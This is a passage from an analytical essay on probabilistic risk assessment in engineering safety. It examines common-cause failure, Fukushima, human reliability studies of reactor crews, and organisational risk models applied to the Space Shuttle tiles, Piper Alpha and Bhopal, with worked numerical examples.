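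Pooled figures average over many causes as well as many plants, so they can be wrong for a particular plant. Suppose one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance error, half of those errors also disable the partner pump, and no other failure does. The beta factor is then 0.05. The true figure may be close to zero at a plant where different mechanics service the two pumps in different weeks, and nearer 0.1 at a plant where one mechanic services both on the same afternoon. Analysts at both plants would take 0.05 from the published estimates, and the calculated risk would not change if either plant adopted the other's maintenance practice.

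The average can mislead even more after a component has failed. In this example, if pump A has just failed because of a maintenance error, the chance that pump B is also disabled is one in two, ten times the beta factor. So when the NRC judges how serious a lapse at a plant was, its analysts raise the common-cause probability if the lapse could have affected all the redundant components. In the agency's experience, this adjustment often contributes substantially to the result.

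Vesely and colleagues describe a similar division of labour. The parameters apply to failures in similar conditions, and when common-cause failure contributes a lot to the risk, analysts look for the particular causes and for ways to protect against them. This is sensible, but that search is a separate piece of engineering. A manager can learn from a beta factor that shared causes account for 98 per cent of the pumps' joint failures, but not whether to change the oil supplier or the maintenance rota.

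Specialists have been trying to build the causes into the model. The alpha-factor model rests on an empirical ratio of shared to independent failures, and in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, O'Connor and Mosleh propose a version that treats causes separately. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton were still assessing one such approach in July 2026, in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*. Joint failures are already scarce, and splitting the records by cause leaves fewer events for estimating each parameter.

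### One tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and left only one of them, at Unit 6, able to supply power. Two others, which were air-cooled, stayed dry, but the water had disabled the switchgear that connected them to the plant. The three reactors that had been running, Units 1 to 3, suffered core damage.

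A beta factor is of no use for an event like this. If each generator fails once in a hundred demands and the beta factor is again 0.05, a reactor with two generators would lose both about once in 1,700 demands. With a tsunami of that height and the switchgear in basements, the probability of losing both was close to one. The air-cooled generators also show the limits of diversity, since their different design kept them in working order but didn't help once the water had flooded their switchgear.

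The tsunami also undermines a step in the event tree. Multiplying the frequency of losing normal cooling by the probability that emergency cooling fails is valid only if whatever stops the normal cooling does not also affect the emergency pumps. At Fukushima, the same earthquake cut off grid power and caused the tsunami that disabled the backup.

PRA can remedy this by treating the flood as an initiating event with its own event tree. Suppose a flood that stops the normal cooling and drowns both pumps comes once in 10,000 years. It adds 0.0001 overheatings a year, while everything else in the example adds up to about 0.000015, so the total is nearly eight times what it was. If the flood comes once in 1,000 years instead, the new total is almost nine times as high as that. Once an analyst includes the flood, the answer depends mostly on what geologists and oceanographers know about floods,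 and hardly at all on how reliable the pumps are.

In *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake*, NRC staff (Siu, Compton and colleagues, 2016) sorted the accident's lessons for PRA into "reminders", where existing methods are probably adequate if analysts use them properly, and "challenges", where the methods are not developed enough for routine use. This distinction separates poor practice from limits of the method.

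One of the reminders is to avoid premature screening. Screening is the step in which analysts drop hazards they judge too unlikely to need a full analysis. Specialists had known since the early days of PRA that hazards from outside the plant could matter, but many did not consider it essential to analyse them. Siu and colleagues write that external floods "were generally discounted prior to Fukushima". An earlier warning came in 1999, when a storm at the Blayais plant in France cut its grid connection and then drove waves on top of a high tide into the plant. The sequence was much like Fukushima's on a smaller scale, and the review notes that the PRA community did not react to it.

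The challenges include hazards that arrive together, such as an earthquake and the tsunami or fires it causes. Siu and colleagues say that a full treatment of all such combinations is beyond the current state of practice, although analysts can set rough upper bounds on the risk and could probably do detailed simulations on a limited scale. Another challenge is accidents at several reactors on one site. Crews at Fukushima spent most of a day bringing in mobile power supplies and connecting one to a system at Unit 2. Minutes after it began to supply power, a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the equipment and its connections. A PRA that models one reactor at a time cannot represent that sequence. The plant's accident procedures also assumed that only one unit would be in trouble.

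The review also criticises a shortcut that it calls "game over" modelling, in which the analyst assumes that any flood above a certain height destroys the core. This distorts the choice between remedies, though it may look cautious. It makes a higher sea wall look useful and hides the benefit of watertight doors, better warnings and flood-resistant switchgear. The shortcut also draws attention away from smaller floods. At the Onagawa plant, the same tsunami stayed below the level of the site but still surged past a barrier and caused significant flooding, after the earthquake had already cut several power lines. When the NRC had American plants inspected after Fukushima, it found similar weaknesses. Water well below the height that a plant was designed for could get in through failed seals or by routes that nobody had analysed.

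Despite this long list, Siu and colleagues call PRA an imperfect tool that is useful when properly employed. The International Atomic Energy Agency found that Fukushima had too little protection against a tsunami and against common-cause failure of critical safety functions. Siu and colleagues argue that PRA should in principle be a natural way to find such a weakness, and add that analyses from before 2011 matched the basic course of the accident reasonably well. But those PRAs started with the core already damaged and followed what happened next, so their success is little evidence that analysts would have foreseen how the plant would lose its power.

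The plant's owner, TEPCO, had more warning than the PRA community did. It had designed the plant's defences for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 a calculation for TEPCO gave a possible height of more than 15 metres, but the company had not strengthened the defences when the wave came. This supports the defenders of PRA in one respect. With a single design height, people tend to ask only whether the next wave will exceed it. A PRA of floods needs a curve showing how often waves of each height arrive, and a 15-metre wave would have been on that curve even if experts disagreed about its frequency. For this reason, the review recommends estimates that reflect the whole range of informed opinion.

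Still, PRA doesn't require a company to draw the curve. Its defenders are right that analysts can model external hazards, and a fault tree could easily have represented a tsunami that stopped a dozen generators. But analysts had been able to do this for decades and mostly hadn't, which the review attributes partly to biases within their own community. Leveson can fairly ask what in the method would have corrected those biases. She would also need to show that STPA does better, since an STPA analyst also has to think of the tsunami, or at least ask how new tsunami research reaches the people who decide the height of the seawall.

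Adding Fukushima to the failure database would not solve the problem either, because a tsunami that disabled generators on the Japanese coast provides very little evidence about generators in Nebraska. Siu and colleagues remind analysts that they need good grounds for excluding rare events from their data, but including this one in an average would overstate the risk at every inland plant and still greatly understate it at exposed coastal plants. For those coastal plants, analysts have to include the flood in the tree as a named event, with a frequency they are prepared to defend.

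## Control-room crews: predicted and observed human error

Analysts have included operator errors in fault trees as basic events since the early reactor PRAs. Leveson objects that they treat error as a departure from a prescribed sequence, whereas she thinks operators usually err because they misunderstand the plant. Apostolakis had already conceded in 2003 that PRA handled errors during an accident badly.

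Two later studies tested how well human reliability analysis (HRA) predicts such errors. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) used a simulator in Norway, and *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes its American successor. In both, analysts predicted how licensed crews would handle simulated accidents, and researchers compared the predictions with what the crews did.

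### From an operator to a basic event

THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), published in 1983, set the pattern for most later methods. The analyst breaks the response to an accident into tasks, takes a nominal error probability for each, and adjusts it for the conditions. French, Bedford and colleagues (2011) write in *Human Reliability Analysis* that early methods of this kind essentially treat the operator as another component. SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC has used in several regulatory applications, adjusts the nominal probability with multipliers.

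In the plant with two pumps, the operator must start pump B if pump A delivers no water. Let the nominal probability that the operator misjudges the situation be 0.01. Stress doubles it, poor training multiplies it by ten, and ample time divides it by ten (the multipliers are for illustration):

0.01 × 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.02

"Operator does not start pump B" becomes a basic event, O, and the tree gains a minimal cut set, {A, O}, with probability 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002. This is twenty times the probability that both pumps break down independently, but less than half the 0.00005 that shared causes add.

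Analysts also adjust for dependence between errors. Suppose a supervisor is there to catch the operator's mistake and has the same error probability. If the two erred independently, both would fail with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But they work the same shift and read the same panel. For what THERP calls high dependence, the probability that the second person fails, given that the first has, lies halfway between 0.02 and 1:

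(1 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.51

Both then fail with probability 0.02 × 0.51, or about 0.01. The supervisor halves the risk instead of cutting it fiftyfold.

Now suppose the "pump A running" light misleads the operator, and the analyst multiplies the error probability by 50 to allow for it. The result is 1, and without the factor of 0.1 for ample time it would be 10, which can't be a probability. When several factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore multiplies the odds of an error instead. The nominal odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 100 (2 × 10 × 0.1 × 50) gives 100 to 99, a probability of about 0.5.

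The multiplier of 50 raises the probability of error but doesn't describe what the operator believes. A supervisor who trusts the same light will probably reach the same wrong conclusion, whatever level of dependence the analyst has chosen.

### Errors of commission

Analysts have found errors of omission easier to model than errors of commission. For omissions, they can estimate how likely the crew is to miss each required action, but they have no comparable list of the wrong actions a crew might take. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water because they inferred from their instruments that the reactor had too much water. An analyst who considered only omissions would have missed this error.

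Some actions that turn out to be harmful aren't errors when people take them. In *I Still Have Nightmares About That Class*, Siu (2021) gives a timeline for Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi. Six minutes after the earthquake, a backup cooling system called the isolation condenser started automatically. Eleven minutes later the crew took it out of service because the reactor was cooling faster than its technical specifications allowed. They then decided one half of the system was enough and began switching that half on and off.

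The tsunami cut off AC power at 15:37, and over the next 13 minutes the control room lost its instruments, including the displays of the condenser's valves and the reactor's water level. An hour after losing power, the crew still couldn't tell how much water the reactor held and had not restarted the condenser. An analyst looking for departures from procedure would have had no reason to list the crew's decision to stop the condenser.

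The NRC's ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) has analysts search for such situations. They take an unsafe act, such as switching off a running pump, and look for an "error-forcing context", a combination of plant conditions and other influences that makes the act likely. In the two-pump plant, a faulty gauge might show the vessel overfilling while the written procedure tells the operator to stop the pumps if that happens. If this context arises in one accident in a hundred, and half of all operators would then stop the pumps, the probability is:

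0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

Most of the work in ATHEANA goes into finding the context and estimating how often it arises. STPA analysts do similar work when they look for unsafe control actions and their causes, but ATHEANA ends with a probability, which comes from expert judgement.

The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, began developing a newer method, IDHEAS, to reduce the variation between analysts. Analysts using it look for ways a crew could fail, such as missing an alarm or acting on misleading data, and then use decision trees to get from the conditions to a probability. This makes it easier than in ATHEANA to follow how a scenario leads to a probability, but the analyst still has to identify the misleading data. Neither simulator study tested IDHEAS.

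### Fourteen crews at Halden

Fourteen crews who ran real reactors were tested at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, on a full-scope simulator of a pressurised water reactor. They did not know what accidents to expect. Thirteen teams of analysts produced 14 sets of predictions of the crews' performance, nearly all with different methods. Staff analysed the crews' performance without having seen the predictions, and assessors reviewed the predictions before seeing the results.

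In this type of reactor, steam generators pass heat from the radioactive water around the core to clean water, which boils. In two scenarios a tube inside a steam generator broke, and in the other two the steam generators lost their supply of clean water. Each pair had an easy version and a complex one. The researchers defined 15 actions across the four scenarios, set time limits for many of them, and counted a crew as failing if it acted too late. The table gives some of the results the NRC reports.

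| Action | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice within five minutes that a relief valve is leaking after the crew closed it | Clear signs of the leak appear only later | 7 of 7 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Two of three level gauges wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | Gauges working | 0 of 10 |
| Find and isolate the broken steam generator | Radiation readings missing and a steam pipe broken | 7 of 14 |
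| Find and isolate the broken steam generator | Normal readings | 1 of 14 |

The gauges in the second row are a good test of Leveson's view. A crew that cannot get water to the steam generators must eventually cool the core directly, by letting hot water out of the reactor and pumping cold water in. Under the written procedure, crews were to start doing this when the reactor's pressure rose too high, or when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 per cent. Two gauges never read below 12 per cent, so the second condition never appeared to be met.

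Only one crew worked out what was wrong. Its reactor operator noticed the odd readings and persuaded the supervisor to act when the level was down to 3 per cent. Two other crews started in time more or less by accident. One had switched on an emergency injection system that the plant did not need, and the other had failed to lower the pressure in the steam generators as the procedure required. In both cases the reactor's pressure rose until it met the first condition. All three crews count as successes in a tally of successes and failures.

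Two of the crews that failed suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the normal water supply. In one of these crews, the supervisor did not accept the operators' suspicion. The other five crews that failed did not notice the problem, although two of them had the level trends on display.

This fits Leveson's account closely. The crews were wrong about the water level, and following the procedure more carefully would not have corrected their mistake. The failure rate may not apply to a real plant, because the crews were one member short, which added to their workload, and they trained for this accident only once every six years.

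### How good the predictions were

For the tube rupture, the analysts' combined predictions put the four hardest actions in the right order but barely separated the easy ones. Individual analyses did less well, and many of their rankings did not match the actions' observed difficulty.

Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the probabilities spread over a factor of ten or slightly more for the loss of water, and over a factor of about a hundred, on average, for the tube rupture. This is less than the three to four orders of magnitude that Leveson reports for PRA, but the Halden analysts were estimating single actions from the researchers' detailed descriptions. No method was consistently high or low, so a regulator can't choose one as the cautious option.

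The most worrying errors were low predicted failure probabilities for hard actions. A team using ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, gave a probability of 0.025 for missing the leaking valve. If that were right and the crews erred independently, the probability of all seven missing it would be about six in a trillion. Another team gave 0.02 for failing to isolate the broken steam generator in the complex version, and half the crews failed. If an analyst underestimated event O in the two-pump plant by the same factor of 25, the true probability of the cut set {A, O} would be 0.0005 instead of 0.00002. The probability of losing emergency cooling, with shared causes and the power supply included, would be nearly four times the calculated figure.

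Both teams had wrongly assumed that once a crew entered the right emergency procedure, it had finished diagnosing the accident and only had to carry out the steps. Leveson attributes this view of operators to PRA, and here it led directly to inaccurate estimates. (Boeing also relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would recognise a fault in the 737 MAX.) The procedures did not cover every variation in the scenarios, so crews had to keep interpreting what they saw. When the first team included diagnosis in its analysis of the loss of water, it identified many of the important influences on the crews.

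The rules for dependence erred in the opposite direction. After the steam generators ran dry, the seven late crews had another 25 minutes to start emergency cooling before the core was damaged, and all of them did. Most analysts had used THERP's rules, under which a first failure makes a second more likely. But conditions had changed in the crews' favour. The readings had gone flat at different levels, which made the faulty gauges easier to spot, and a task that had distracted some crews was gone. The ASEP team had put the probability of a second failure at 0.312. If that were correct, all seven crews would still succeed about 7 per cent of the time, so the result alone is weak evidence against the estimate. The reasons the crews recovered are better evidence that analysts should consider what new information reaches a crew, as well as whether the same people are still in the room.

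The study could not check small probabilities. When all 14 crews succeeded at a task, the data were consistent with a failure probability anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8. PRAs often contain human error probabilities near the bottom of that range, and a simulator study would need thousands of runs to confirm one directly.

Methods for analyzing how a crew could fail, including ATHEANA and the French method MERMOS, generally gave fuller accounts of the problems than methods based on multipliers. The failure scenarios they described often matched what the crews did, but their probabilities were not reliably closer to the observed failure rates. The ATHEANA team's probabilities for the tube rupture mostly fitted poorly. After seeing those results, the team calibrated its analysis to the Halden crews, and its probabilities for the loss of feedwater fitted very closely. The improvement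 is encouraging for analysts who can observe the crews first, but much of it may have come from the data rather than the method.

### Nine teams at an American plant

At Halden only SPAR-H had two teams, so the study couldn't separate the effect of a method from that of the people using it. In the American study, two teams used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H, two used ASEP, and three used a pair of methods from the Electric Power Research Institute. Unlike the Halden teams, these teams could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

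Four crews from the plant faced three scenarios in its training simulator: a loss of water to the steam generators followed by a broken tube, a loss of cooling and sealing water for the reactor coolant pumps, and a broken tube alone. The researchers defined five actions but obtained crew data for only four.

Forester and colleagues found that predicted error probabilities mostly fell as observed difficulty fell, and that the predictions varied less than at Halden. The plant visits may have helped, but some analysts had also taken part in the earlier study and most knew its results, so part of the improvement may have come from practice on similar problems.

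With so few crews, the study is weak evidence about the size of any probability. Even if crews get a task wrong half the time, there is a one in sixteen chance that it will go right four times in a row. The comparison between teams is more informative because it doesn't depend on the number of crews.

The teams still disagreed significantly about each action, though those using ASEP gave somewhat more consistent estimates than those using SPAR-H. Teams with similar estimates sometimes had different reasons for them. One might attribute most of the risk to misunderstanding the situation and another to mistakes in carrying out the response. For the two-pump plant, two teams could both report 0.02, but one might recommend a better indicator light and the other more practice at starting the pump.

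Some of the disagreement came from gaps in the methods' guidance, which left analysts to decide which factor covered a given problem and how heavily to weight it. Some came from the analysts themselves, who formed different impressions from their interviews with trainers and used different criteria for deciding when a crew would notice and correct its own mistake.

### Representing a wrong belief and predicting one

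The analysts' reply to Leveson is sound as a claim about what PRA can represent. An analyst using ATHEANA or MERMOS can describe a crew that misreads the water level, explain why it does so, and put the result into a fault tree. SPAR-H and THERP represent the crew's mistaken belief only indirectly, through a multiplier or a probability of misdiagnosis.

The evidence for prediction is weaker. The NRC concludes that HRA can predict crew performance but needs important improvements. That seems fair for the analysts' accounts of how crews would fail, but too favorable to the probabilities they assigned.

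The researchers chose the accidents, so the analysts at Halden did not have to think of two faulty gauges themselves, whereas analysts doing a real PRA would. The NRC acknowledges that the study did not fully test ATHEANA's search for error-forcing contexts, because the researchers had largely fixed the contexts in advance. The 15 actions were also things that crews were supposed to do, so the study mostly measured omissions and delays and is poor evidence about whether analysts can predict errors of commission.

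No team used STPA, so neither study shows that it would have done better. An STPA analyst would ask what happens if the operator receives wrong feedback about the water level, so the analyst would have a good chance of listing the faulty gauges. But STPA would not provide an estimate of whether such gauges would mislead one crew in a hundred or seven in ten. The plant could still act on the finding, for example by displaying level trends more prominently or training crews on faulty gauges, but it would need some estimate of that number to decide whether to spend money on this problem before others.

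French and colleagues recommend using HRA mainly for improvements of this kind, and consider its numbers too poor for the risk estimates regulators expect when licensing a plant. They add that most methods deal with short, sequential, easily described tasks, while many serious mistakes happen elsewhere. At the THORP nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, signs of a leak were available for months before anyone discovered it in 2005. People misinterpreted or dismissed them because the prevailing attitude was that the system was free of error. An analyst working through the tasks in an emergency procedure would not have found that attitude.

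## Piper Alpha and the Space Shuttle tiles: management in a risk model

The whole organisation at THORP shared the attitude, not just one crew, and Leveson argues that PRA leaves organisations out. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, has tried to include them since about 1990. She studied the Space Shuttle's heat shield twelve years before the loss of Columbia, and the Piper Alpha oil platform after a fire destroyed it.

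### The tiles that mattered most

After the loss of Challenger, NASA asked Paté-Cornell to analyze the risks of some part of the Shuttle. *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003) reports that she passed over the O-ring seals that had failed on Challenger because she expected NASA to work on those anyway and wanted to find the cause of the next accident. She chose the tiles that shield the orbiter, the winged craft that carries the crew, from the heat of re-entry. She and her student Paul Fischbeck delivered their report in December 1990.

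Paté-Cornell and Dillon report in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (2001) that only two tiles had failed in flight by the time of the tile study. One had a weak bond, and the other was hit by debris, probably insulation from the external fuel tank. Neither failure damaged the orbiter's skin, so the risk could not be estimated by counting accidents. In *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994), Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck instead divided the orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each: that a tile comes off, that its neighbours follow, that heat burns through the skin under the gap, and that the burn-through disables a critical system underneath.

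Some invented figures show why all four matter. In a very hot zone, suppose a tile comes off on one flight in 10,000, heat then burns through 15 per cent of the time (averaged over small gaps and large ones), and one burn-through in ten disables something critical:

0.0001 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.0000015

In a cooler zone that lies in the path of debris, suppose tiles come off ten times as often, heat burns through half as often, and eight burn-throughs in ten disable something critical:

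0.001 × 0.075 × 0.8 = 0.00006

The cooler zone is forty times as dangerous as the hotter one. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck found a similar pattern on the real orbiter, where some of the most critical tiles were not in the hottest areas. About 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk, so an average tile in that group carried roughly 32 times the risk of an average tile outside it. The black tiles on the orbiter's underside contributed about a tenth of the total risk of losing a Shuttle.

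Part of the risk came from maintenance work, and the model included two errors that technicians could make. They could fail to centre a tile in its cavity or let the bonding material dry before pressing the tile down, and either mistake could make the bond much weaker.

Another part came from the way NASA had divided the work. The Kennedy Space Center in Florida maintained the tiles, while the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the tank whose insulation was hitting them. The connection was established only after a chemical analysis of the cavity left by a missing tile. A PRA of the tiles based only on their failure records would have included the damage but given nobody a reason to contact Marshall about the insulation.

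Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck recommended that NASA inspect the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforce the insulation that could hit them. They calculated that such changes could cut the probability of an accident caused by the tiles by about 70 per cent. If the tiles accounted for a tenth of the Shuttle's risk, this would reduce the total risk by about 7 per cent without a new heat shield. By 1994 NASA was using their ranking, along with temperature charts, to set maintenance priorities, and Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that managers at Kennedy had ordered special testing on zones of tiles.

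Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February 2003. According to the investigation board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, foam from the tank had critically damaged the leading edge of the left wing. That edge was made of reinforced carbon panels, not tiles. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck had identified the right source of debris but studied a different part of the heat shield, so their estimate for the tiles did not show how well a carbon panel would withstand a blow. Paté-Cornell told Ruvinsky that the study was a risk analysis, not a prediction.

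Still, the recommendation about the tank is impressive in hindsight, because better insulation would have protected the wing's edge as well as the tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) criticises Shuttle safety staff for often accepting critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools for a better assessment. A risk model can include an organisation's weaknesses, but that organisation still decides what to do about the results.

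### Piper Alpha, worked backwards

The July 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, in the North Sea, killed 167 people and caused billions of dollars of damage. In *Learning from the Piper Alpha accident* (1993), Paté-Cornell rejects the idea that it was an unpredictable act of God. She starts with the events of the accident, identifies the decisions and actions that made each one more likely, and looks for the causes of those decisions in the company's structure, procedures and culture.

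The leak that started the disaster illustrates the three layers. A day crew had taken a safety valve off one of two pumps for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate. That evening the other pump stopped. The night crew did not know the valve was missing, so they started the first pump, and flammable liquid escaped past the plate. The leak was the event, starting the pump was the action, and the organisational cause was a permit system that did not pass information about dismantled equipment from one shift to the other.

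The fire-fighting system had a similar history. Crews had switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual to keep divers from being sucked into the intakes, and after the explosion nobody managed to start them. No pump failure rate covers this, because the pumps were not broken. Vesely and his co-authors would say that the switch to manual invalidated the PRA's assumptions. Paté-Cornell's approach is better because she treats the decision as something the analyst can include in the model with its own probability.

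A companion paper, *Risk analysis and risk management for offshore platforms*, uses the same layers to find remedies, which range from extra redundancy to changes in maintenance procedures. It then develops an explicit PRA model.

However, Piper Alpha is weaker evidence than the tiles, because investigators knew after the fire which of the platform's thousands of decisions to trace. An analyst working a year earlier would not have known.

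### From a policy to the top event

Murphy and Paté-Cornell (1996) turned this way of working into a general method in *The SAM Framework* (SAM stands for system, actions, management). They begin with much the same complaint as Leveson, that classical PRA concentrates on the physical system and does not explicitly connect component performance to organisational factors. Paté-Cornell and Murphy describe applications to Piper Alpha, the Shuttle's heat shield, and the risks to patients under anaesthesia.

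The general structure is a weighted sum. Let M be a state of management, such as an inspection policy, and let d be a decision or action that somebody might take under it:

P(accident | M) = Σ P(d | M) × P(accident | d), summed over every d

An ordinary fault tree gives the last factor, the probability of an accident once people have acted in a given way. The analyst supplies the factor before it, the probability that they act that way under a given management. The sum is valid only if management affects the probability of an accident solely through the listed decisions. If the managers who cut inspections also buy cheaper pumps, the model must include that purchase too.

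In *Organizational Factors in Reliability Models*, Paté-Cornell had proposed estimating how often errors occur during a component's life and how likely a given procedure is to detect them. The plant with two pumps can be treated in this way. Suppose that mechanics make a mistake during servicing that would disable both pumps, with probability 0.0005, and that an inspector then has to approve the work. A full check always catches the mistake. An inspector who signs the form without looking never does. After a full check, the probability of losing emergency cooling is the original 0.000101. After a signature without a check, the mistake adds 0.0005, which makes 0.000601. Now suppose the inspectors report to the safety department and do the full check 90 per cent of the time:

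0.9 × 0.000101 + 0.1 × 0.000601 = 0.000151

This is the figure that the beta factor gave earlier, but here the shared cause has a name and a remedy. Next, suppose managers start paying inspectors a bonus for getting the pumps back into service quickly, and full checks fall to 50 per cent:

0.5 × 0.000101 + 0.5 × 0.000601 = 0.000351

The top event is now 2.3 times as likely, although the pumps, the power supply and the mechanics have not changed. If normal cooling is lost once every ten years, the plant overheats about once every 28,000 years instead of about once every 66,000.

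The model can also compare a management change with an engineering one, which an ordinary PRA of the plant could not do. At the plant with the bonus, a second power supply would cut the probability by at most 0.0001. Abolishing the bonus would cut it by 0.0002 and would probably be cheaper.

The weakest part of this calculation is the estimate that the bonus reduces full checks to 50 per cent. If it reduced them only to 80 per cent, abolishing it would lower the risk by just 0.00005, and the second power supply would be the better choice. The two options are equally good at 70 per cent. In most studies of this kind, the analyst would get the figure by asking experts, who could easily disagree about whether it is 80 or 50. But the company could check this one by having somebody re-inspect a sample of approved pumps. Many of the probabilities in a management layer describe ordinary working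 habits, which are far easier to observe than accidents.

### Bhopal with a shared cause

Later methods extended the idea from single decisions to weaknesses that affect many components at once. Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis published WPAM, the Work Process Analysis Model, in 1994. Its users go through routine work such as maintenance step by step, look for organisational weaknesses that could affect several components, and adjust the probabilities of the minimal cut sets to match. (Apostolakis was thus a co-author of one of these methods about a decade before his article saying that PRAs might never capture safety culture.)

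Mosleh and colleagues developed hybrid causal logic, which joins event trees and fault trees to a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of influences in which each variable's probabilities depend on the states of the variables that affect it. "Cost-cutting" can be one variable, with arrows to "inspection skipped", "training shortened" and "spare parts not ordered", which in turn set the probabilities of basic events. In 2009, Mohaghegh and Mosleh set out SoTeRiA (Socio-Technical Risk Analysis), which adds a theory of which organisational variables belong in the network and how they affect one another.

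These methods offer an answer to Leveson's Bhopal example, which beta factors did not. Suppose that the company spends 2 per cent of its time in severe cost-cutting, that each of the five safeguards is then out half of the time, and that none is ever out otherwise. Each is out one day in a hundred overall, as in the earlier calculation, since 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. But the probability that all five are out together is:

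0.02 × 0.5⁵ = 0.000625, or one day in 1,600

The table adds a milder case, worked out in the same way.

| Share of time spent cost-cutting | Each safeguard out during that time | Each safeguard out overall | All five out together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | – | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 10 billion |
| 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in a million |
| 2 per cent | 50 per cent | 1 day in 100 | 1 day in 1,600 |

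A PRA with a management layer can therefore represent what happened at Bhopal, and Leveson is wrong if she means that it can't. But the table also weakens the defenders' case. The assumption about management changes the answer by a factor of more than six million, yet the third column is the same in every row, so an analyst who has only the record of each safeguard cannot tell the rows apart.

If the company recorded which safeguards were out on the same day, a year of entries would probably be enough to distinguish the last row from the first. On the night of the Bhopal accident, a visitor with a list of the safeguards could have found, without any probability model, that they were all out.

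### Marais's objections

The fullest attack on these methods from Leveson's side is a doctoral thesis she supervised at MIT, Marais's *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (2005). Marais assessed PRA against 15 criteria, including whether it is practical, whether outsiders can evaluate it, and whether it warns an organisation that it is approaching the limits of safe behaviour. She concluded that PRA did not convincingly meet any of them. That verdict is too harsh, and it is hard to reconcile with her own remark that the nuclear industry uses PRA widely and regards it as cost-effective.

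Marais's specific objections are better. She argues that the insights SAM and WPAM offer into organisations are too general to improve the safety of a particular system. The tile study did rank particular tiles and point to particular insulation, but the ranking came mostly from the physical part of the model, which covered where debris hit and what lay under the skin. The study's organisational finding, that two space centres should talk to each other, is closer to the general advice she had in mind. Her objection is fair for such advice, but it does not apply where the analyst has linked a policy to a particular event, as with the inspectors' bonus.

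Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, had made a related criticism, partly of her own earlier work. In 1995 she had proposed a model with three levels: the events of an accident, the conditions that allowed them, and the systemic factors behind those conditions. If a car skids into a tree, the skid is an event, the lack of anti-lock brakes is a condition, and the reasons the car lacked them are systemic factors. When she tried the model on eight aerospace accidents, it worked better than a plain chain of events but gave her little help in choosing which conditions and systemic factors to include. She reached the same judgement about other attempts to add organisational levels to event chains.

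SAM has this problem as well. Its formula sums over decisions but doesn't specify which decisions to list. STPA gives some guidance, since its users draw the managers and regulators as controllers and go through their commands one at a time. An analyst could sensibly use STPA to make the list and SAM to weigh the entries, though Leveson would disapprove of the second step.

Marais also objects that fault trees and event trees cannot represent feedback or adaptation. Suppose managers at the plant with two pumps take every year without an accident as proof that they can safely inspect less, and the rate of full checks falls by five percentage points a year, from 90 per cent to 50 after eight years. Losing emergency cooling is then 2.3 times as likely as at the start, but a PRA from the first year still gives the original probability of 0.000151. Managers are unlikely to notice the change from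 the accident record, because even the worse plant should overheat only once in about 28,000 years.

An analyst who measures the inspection rate every year and reruns the model will see the risk rise. But the fault tree can't predict the rise, because it has no feedback loops, and here the absence of accidents leads to cuts that make accidents more likely. Marais and Leveson both use system dynamics, a technique for simulating such loops over time. Leveson used it with STPA on Ontario's public water system, and Marais used it to describe recurring patterns such as complacency and eroding safety, including several at NASA.

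Defenders of PRA have adopted system dynamics too. In 2009 Mohaghegh, Kazemi and Mosleh described a hybrid technique that combines it with Bayesian networks, event trees and fault trees. In the pump example, a simulation would supply the inspection rate for each year, and the fault tree would use that rate to calculate the probability of losing cooling. The trees alone lack the feedback loop, but a larger model that contains them can include it. Analysts would still have to estimate how fast managers cut inspections when nothing goes wrong, and that estimate is just as uncertain in Leveson's simulations.

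Marais's most damaging objection is to what PRAs leave out in practice. She describes a PRA of the International Space Station that had 65 event trees, 450 fault trees and 1,500 basic events but included no human or software errors. She also argues that no PRA for a plant like Chernobyl would have assumed that operators would disable the safety systems to finish a test rather than postpone it for six months. In her view, analysts could predict such pressures but usually ignore them because including them would make the PRA unworkable.

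An omission can also change the organisation's behaviour. In 2000 a cooling pipe cracked on the British nuclear submarine *Tireless*. The PRA had not considered that possibility, which may be why maintenance crews had never checked the pipe.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon largely agree about NASA. They write that the Shuttle PRAs then in progress seemed to contain no analysis of process errors such as the tile technicians' mistakes, although the tile study had shown how to include them several years earlier. NASA's analysts also seemed to assume that astronauts made no mistakes, except perhaps at landing. Paté-Cornell and Dillon partly defend these omissions on the grounds that errors already reflected in the failure data need no separate treatment, but add that the data may not include rare errors with catastrophic results.

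They also found that NASA had divided the PRA between two centres, Johnson and Marshall. The teams chose events and treated data differently, so nobody could directly compare the results. Paté-Cornell and Dillon wanted a single model covering the whole Shuttle to catch problems that crossed from one part to another, as the foam had.

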